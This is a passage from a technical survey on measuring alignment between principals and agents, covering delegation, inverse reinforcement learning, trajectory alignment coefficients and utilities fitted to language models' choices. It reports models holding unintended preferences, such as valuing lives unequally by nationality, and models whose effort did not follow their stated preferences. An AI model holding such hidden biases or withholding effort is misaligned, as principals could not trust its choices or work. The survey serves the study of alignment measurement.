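| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both | Leave closed |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob | Open |
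| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob | Open |

Alice expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 on her own and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9 if Bob acts for her, so she benefits from delegating at any fee below 1.23. By Herrmann and colleagues' score, Bob's advantage is 1.46, because the score counts what Alice misses by rightly leaving the third box closed, and she meets that box more often than he does. If she relied on the score and paid a fee of 1.4, she would expect 0.5, less than she expects on her own. Comparing expected payoffs is therefore safer when the two parties face different problems.

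If an agent's reach is good enough, the principal may benefit from delegating even without alignment. Suppose the principal can get at most 4 on its own, while the agent must choose between contracts worth 5 and 6 to the principal. An agent with exactly opposite preferences, and so an IA of 0, picks the contract worth 5, which is still better for the principal than 4.

Giving an agent access to more options can also raise the amount of alignment needed. If the same agent gained access to a contract worth −100 to the principal, it would choose that contract, while an agent with the principal's preferences would ignore it. Even a principal who fully trusts an agent may have reason not to delegate if delegating leads to worse problems, such as a high-stakes negotiation that would otherwise never have begun.

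A principal who doesn't know the agent's bias, accuracy or reach could delegate some decisions, keep others, and compare the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning algorithm that tries both options and increasingly favours the one with better results so far. They report that it settles on the right choice if the payoffs don't vary much. They recommend such trials only for repeated, low-stakes decisions, since in other cases a single bad result could do more harm than the principal could ever make up for by learning from it.

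## Estimating alignment from observed choices

All the measures so far take the utility functions of the agent and principal as given. In practice, anyone measuring alignment has to estimate both functions from payoffs, behaviour or answers to questions.

### Estimates from observed payoffs

Sourbut and colleagues tested the easiest case, in which an observer sees a random sample of outcomes with every player's payoffs. The observer estimates IA by applying the usual formula to the sampled outcomes alone. In the two-car game, any three of the four outcomes give the first car and its passenger a score between 0.19 and 0.29, close to the true 0.24. Two outcomes are too few, because they can only give 0, 0.5 or 1.

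Capability is harder to estimate because it depends on both what an agent achieved and what it could have achieved, and the observer may never see the alternatives. Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the agent sometimes does as well as it can. The observer divides each of the agent's payoffs by the highest one seen when the other players made the same choices. The lowest of these ratios is an upper limit on capability.

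Suppose the second car always takes route A and the first car alternates between routes. The first car gets 3 on A and 2 on B, so the limit is 2/3, although its capability is 0 whenever it takes B. If it always took B, the observer would never see the payoff of 3 and would estimate its capability as 1.

Sourbut and colleagues tested these estimates on 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. They found alignment far easier to estimate than capability, both for single agents and for groups. But the experiment leaves out the hardest part, since the observer already knows what each sampled outcome is worth to both parties. In practice, nobody can look up the numerical value of a trip, even if the passenger can say it was pleasant.

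### Goals and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

An observer who does not know the payoffs may have to infer preferences from actions. In machine learning, this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's reward function. The paper describes an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, where the planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). Every reward function is compatible with that policy, because some planner produces it whatever the reward.

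The second car always takes route A. At least three accounts of its preferences fit this behaviour, and they give very different scores with its passenger:

| The car's preferences | How it chooses | IA |
|---|---|---|
| Its payoffs in the original table | Always makes the best choice | 0.90 |
| Indifferent between all outcomes | Takes A out of habit | 0.50 |
| The opposite of its original payoffs | Always makes the worst choice | 0.005 |

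Watching the car in more situations would not help, because each account can be extended to cover whatever it does there. Choosing the simplest account would not rule out the odd ones either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A pair whose planner ignores the reward function and just follows the policy is almost as simple as the policy. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is more complex, and reversing both the goals and the planner adds only two minus signs to it. These comparisons depend on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold in any reasonable one.

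Whatever policy a helper follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the person's goals or rationality that cannot come from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

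### Assuming how people choose

Most IRL methods assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. A common version, Boltzmann rationality, says that the probability of an action a in state s is proportional to

e^(β·Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and behaving optimally afterwards. The number β is larger for people who make fewer mistakes.

Suppose the passenger on the trip to the beach makes the choices personally, with β = 0.5. Driving directly is worth 9 and a planned stop 7, so the passenger drives directly 73% of the time. At the charging station, a full charge is worth 10 and a top-up 6, so the passenger charges fully 88% of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate from these percentages that the options differ in value by 2 in the first choice and 4 in the second. If the observer also knows the discount factor and the risk of running low, they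 can calculate that the other three policies fall short of the best one by 0.4, 2 and 4.

The passenger's mistakes make this possible. A passenger who never made any would always drive directly and charge fully, so the observer could not tell which policy the passenger ranked second. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. It therefore reveals the complete ranking of policies, which perfectly optimal behaviour generally does not.

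These results require the observer's model of behaviour to be correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses STARC distances to measure the error that results when the model is slightly wrong. A wrong β is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, an observer who assumed β = 1 would infer gaps of 1 and 2, which are half the true gaps.

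Other errors can be much worse. Even an arbitrarily small error in the observer's discount factor can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, equivalent to an IA score of 0.5. Rewards that are equivalent under the wrong factor may not be equivalent under the right one, as in the earlier example of a potential of −1,000 at the charging station. Small errors in the transition probabilities can have the same effect.

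Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If the passenger's rewards were a thousand times smaller, the passenger would charge fully 50.05% of the time, and a passenger with exactly opposite preferences would do so 49.95% of the time. An error of a tenth of a percentage point could therefore make one look like the other. The paper proves that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards has this weakness.

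These are all worst cases. An observer can see when choices are almost random, and can avoid the potential of −1,000 by considering only small or simple reward functions, provided the true one is among them. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards but better models reduced them. Human discounting is a harder problem, since estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and many studies suggest that they do not use a constant discount factor.

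### Asking people to rank behaviour

The measurer can also ask the principal to compare finished pieces of behaviour. The principal doesn't have to plan anything to do this, so the measurer has fewer of the principal's mistakes to account for, but must still assume that the answers are sincere and considered.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses such answers to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories (another word for histories), or of lotteries over them, and the measurer checks which member of each pair has the higher expected return under a proposed reward function. The coefficient is

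(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)·(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they conflict. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In the paper's example, a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The reward function and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

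Only the risky drive exposes the problem. Without it, the person and the reward function would agree on all three remaining pairs, and the coefficient would be 1. Even with it, the coefficient does not show how mild the penalty for crashing is. A penalty of 89 would still give 0.67, while a penalty of 91 would give 1. To learn how bad the person considers a crash, a measurer has to ask about several different risks.

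Comparing all trajectories is impractical, but a small sample may be enough. In a simple simulated task where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Eleven people who work with reinforcement learning then chose between pairs of reward functions for this task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The ranking they used came from the task's performance score rather than a person, so the study shows the coefficient is useful when the principal's ranking is reliable.

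*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from a real person, though that person was one of the researchers. Eleven other practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the adjusted reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time otherwise. With groups of six and five people, both averages have standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

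Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On three simulated tasks, these models matched or outperformed models trained with the standard method. But if the coefficient is the training target, a high value on the training pairs is no longer independent evidence of alignment, so testing alignment requires new comparisons.

The coefficient can also compare a learned reward function with the true one, when that is known. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the best of five learning methods reached 0.72, 0.88 and 0.63 on three simulated movement tasks. If there were no ties, these values mean the learned functions ordered 86%, 94% and 82% of pairs correctly. The worst result was −0.01, no better than chance.

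### Fitting utilities to language models' choices

Researchers can put the same kind of question to an agent that answers in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

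Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If both standard deviations are 1, a model that chooses x 76% of the time has a gap of 1 between the means, and one that chooses it 92% of the time has a gap of 2.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. The largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. But when outcomes are certain, the sizes of the gaps between fitted utilities depend on the assumed form of the randomness in choices. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller for larger models. This test is more important for IA, which requires utilities that predict choices between lotteries.

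Some of the fitted preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues estimated this rate by fitting a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people, so the rate also depends on the curve's shape.

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the models' utilities by cosine similarity, which equals the correlation r if the utilities have a mean of zero. Larger models had more similar utilities. A principal could answer the same questions and calculate an IA score with each model, although the researchers did not do this with real people. They used a citizens' assembly simulated from census profiles as the target for changing a model's utilities, so a good match would show agreement with the simulation rather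 than with actual citizens.

### One ranking or several

A single utility function may be the wrong description of a model even if it predicts most of the model's answers. For example, some models favour whichever option comes first, and averaging over both orders makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the two labels. An indifferent model without this bias gives each label a probability of one half in either order, whereas a biased one favours "A" in both.

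In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven openly available models about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They found inconsistent choices even after controlling for the order of the options, the wording and the labels. In the dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

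Their statistical test is stricter than a check for cycles. If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more decisive of those two choices. Nearly all combinations of model and task failed this test by more than random sampling could explain. These failures rule out a single utility function with the same random noise for every outcome. Chawla and colleagues conclude that they rule out a single utility function with any random noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, which can produce the same failures. If x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, a model would choose x over y 92% of the time but x over z only 65% of the time. Real cycles, like the one in the dilemmas, are stronger evidence against a single utility function, because Mazeika and colleagues'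 formula cannot produce them either.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. They estimated how many rankings were needed to explain each model's choices, giving more weight to rankings the model used more often. For the moral dilemmas, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with the other five models between about two and four. The estimate for answers pooled from many people was 2.6. Estimates near five are less reliable, since the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulations but not five. Several rankings also do not necessarily reflect several sets of values, since the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was about four even when the only question was which isotope had the longer half-life.

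Switching between preferences matters for a principal because an average score can hide it. If an agent has the principal's preferences in half of its conversations and the opposite preferences in the rest, it chooses each option half of the time over many conversations. It therefore looks indifferent and scores 0.5, even though it is either perfectly aligned or completely opposed in any one conversation.

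Estimates of the principal's utilities can be similarly inconsistent if they come from a language model. Some systems have a model estimate a person's utilities from that person's description of what they want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's answers about single items and about pairs of offers fit one utility function measured in dollars, and finds that they do not. A model that passed this test could still be consistently wrong about the person.

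### Preferences that do not affect effort

Even a stable ranking may not show what an agent will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models chose between outcomes that concerned public policies and saving the lives of different groups of people or animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

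The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt included a promise that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

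When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the resulting entries won 77% of the time, so the models could have done better work and the judges could recognise it. Promised outcomes could also affect the results. Entries written for a harmful cause won only 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

One explanation is that the models' answers describe which outcomes they would call better, not which they pursue. Another is that the models did not believe in the sponsor, although the effect of harmful causes suggests that they did not entirely ignore the promise. They may also have wanted the preferred outcome without connecting it to the quality of their writing, which would be a failure of capability, not a lack of preference. The results do not show which explanation is right. A principal who wants a score that predicts how hard an agent will work could fit utilities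 to the work itself, but would then have to tell an agent that does not care from one that cares but plans badly.
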